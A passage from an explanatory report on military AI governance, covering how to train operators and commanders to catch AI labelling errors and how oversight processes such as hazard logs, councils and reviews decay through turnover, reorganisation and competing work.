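Armed forces are spending on several kinds of training. The British ministry says it must recruit outside experts, train some of its own people to a high level and give everyone else a basic understanding of AI. Deloitte, a consultancy, reports that the Defence AI Centre has defined five groups of learners. The broadest, "AI Explorers", covers all employees, who need to know enough to use tools such as the ministry's chatbot. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026), written for a NATO-accredited centre on air power, explains to commanders what AI can do and which risks it brings, without teaching them to build it.

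Basic courses like these can help people ask better questions when they buy or use AI, but it is much less clear that they help an operator catch a wrong label. Background in AI made no clear difference in the West Point experiment, and the Patriot crews' training had taught them to trust the system. No published trial appears to have measured whether a course in AI makes military operators better at catching errors in their systems.

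An army could run such a trial fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign 20 operators to a general course and another 20 to a session on the lorry software's mistakes. Each operator would then work through a set of images that includes 30 wrong labels. Assuming the within-person correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the trial could reliably detect a rise in the share of wrong labels caught from 60% to about 75%. It would probably miss a rise of five percentage points, which might still be worth having.

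The trial should also count correct labels that operators reject, since a course that only makes people more suspicious could raise both figures. Testing the same people six months later would show how quickly the benefit fades. If it has gone by then, a short session every few months is a better use of money than a single long course.

Commanders need a different test. An instructor could give them ten short scenarios, some outside the system's operating limits, and ask whether they would use the system in each. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that troops will be responsible for deciding when to use AI, so they have to recognise when it would be wrong to hand a decision to a machine. A commander who says yes to all ten has not learned this, even if they did well in a written exam.

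### How does the process turn into paperwork?

A process can remain in the records long after people have stopped carrying it out, and staff turnover is the most predictable cause. Suppose operators serve in a unit for two years and leave at a steady rate. If the army trains operators only when the software arrives, half of the unit will be untrained after one year and all of it after two. The records will still show that the unit completed the course. Armies can guard against this by counting how many of the operators on duty have trained on the current version.

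Turnover also removes knowledge of why decisions were made. A new safety officer may find a rule that bans the labels above 900 metres, see no reason for it and relax it to please the crews. If the hazard log records the reason for the rule and the test behind it, the officer can check them before changing anything. The handbook's model cards are meant to be kept up to date for this reason, but someone needs time to update them.

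Competing work can stop the process even when no staff leave. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies discuss shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. In effect, a very small staff had to choose between writing guidance and convening the people meant to follow it. Officials from four components said the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap.

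The council has started meeting again but still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, so GAO asked for one. A charter would cost little and act as a safeguard, because Congress and auditors could see when the council missed a meeting. It wouldn't provide staff to organise the meetings, so the department needs to act on both of GAO's recommendations.

Reorganisation adds to the problem. The AI office replaced an earlier centre in 2022. According to GAO, its head reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved the office under the official in charge of research and engineering. Officials blamed this restructuring for the unfilled posts. The move could help if it brings the staff closer to engineers early in design. But any reorganisation should come with a list of existing duties and the name of the person who takes over each one,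 or some of those duties will stop.

People without authority can also end up writing documents that nobody has to follow. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said in the NPR article on KJZZ's website that the six tenets come from a memo and are not a department instruction, although staff understood them to be important. A project manager under pressure to deliver can set aside a memo more easily than a legal duty. British RAISOs have a firmer basis in JSP 936, but their role is to support and advise, and the ministry leaves most risks to local managers. The Pentagon's independent test office lost about half its posts even though it has a legal mandate.

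For that reason, at least one person outside the project should be able to delay a launch until the evidence is adequate. A more senior official who overrules them should have to sign the decision and give a reason. This would cost very little compared with simulators or training. An army could also use the record of delays to check whether its safeguards are real. If reviewers have examined 40 systems and never delayed one, either every project had adequate evidence or the reviewers had no real power.

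Finally, people stop contributing when nothing happens as a result. In a separate review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO found that the Defense Department was not prepared to share lessons from buying AI with other agencies, because its policies did not require anyone to collect them. Each new buyer may therefore have to discover which contract terms give access to data or allow proper tests. Operators face the same problem when a report about muddy tractors goes into a database and nobody acts on it. They may send another report, but will probably stop after a few.

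The evidence is stronger for some remedies than for others. GAO bases its case for a charter and more staff on interviews and records from the department. The British ministry calls local Responsible AI officers a model for success, citing early examples that it doesn't describe in detail. Nobody has compared units with and without these safeguards.

An inspector can still test a single unit in an afternoon by picking five hazards at random from its log and asking the operators on duty what changed because of each one. The process is working if the operators can name a new limit, a different display or a better drill. If they have never heard of the hazards, the unit is keeping the log mainly for inspections.
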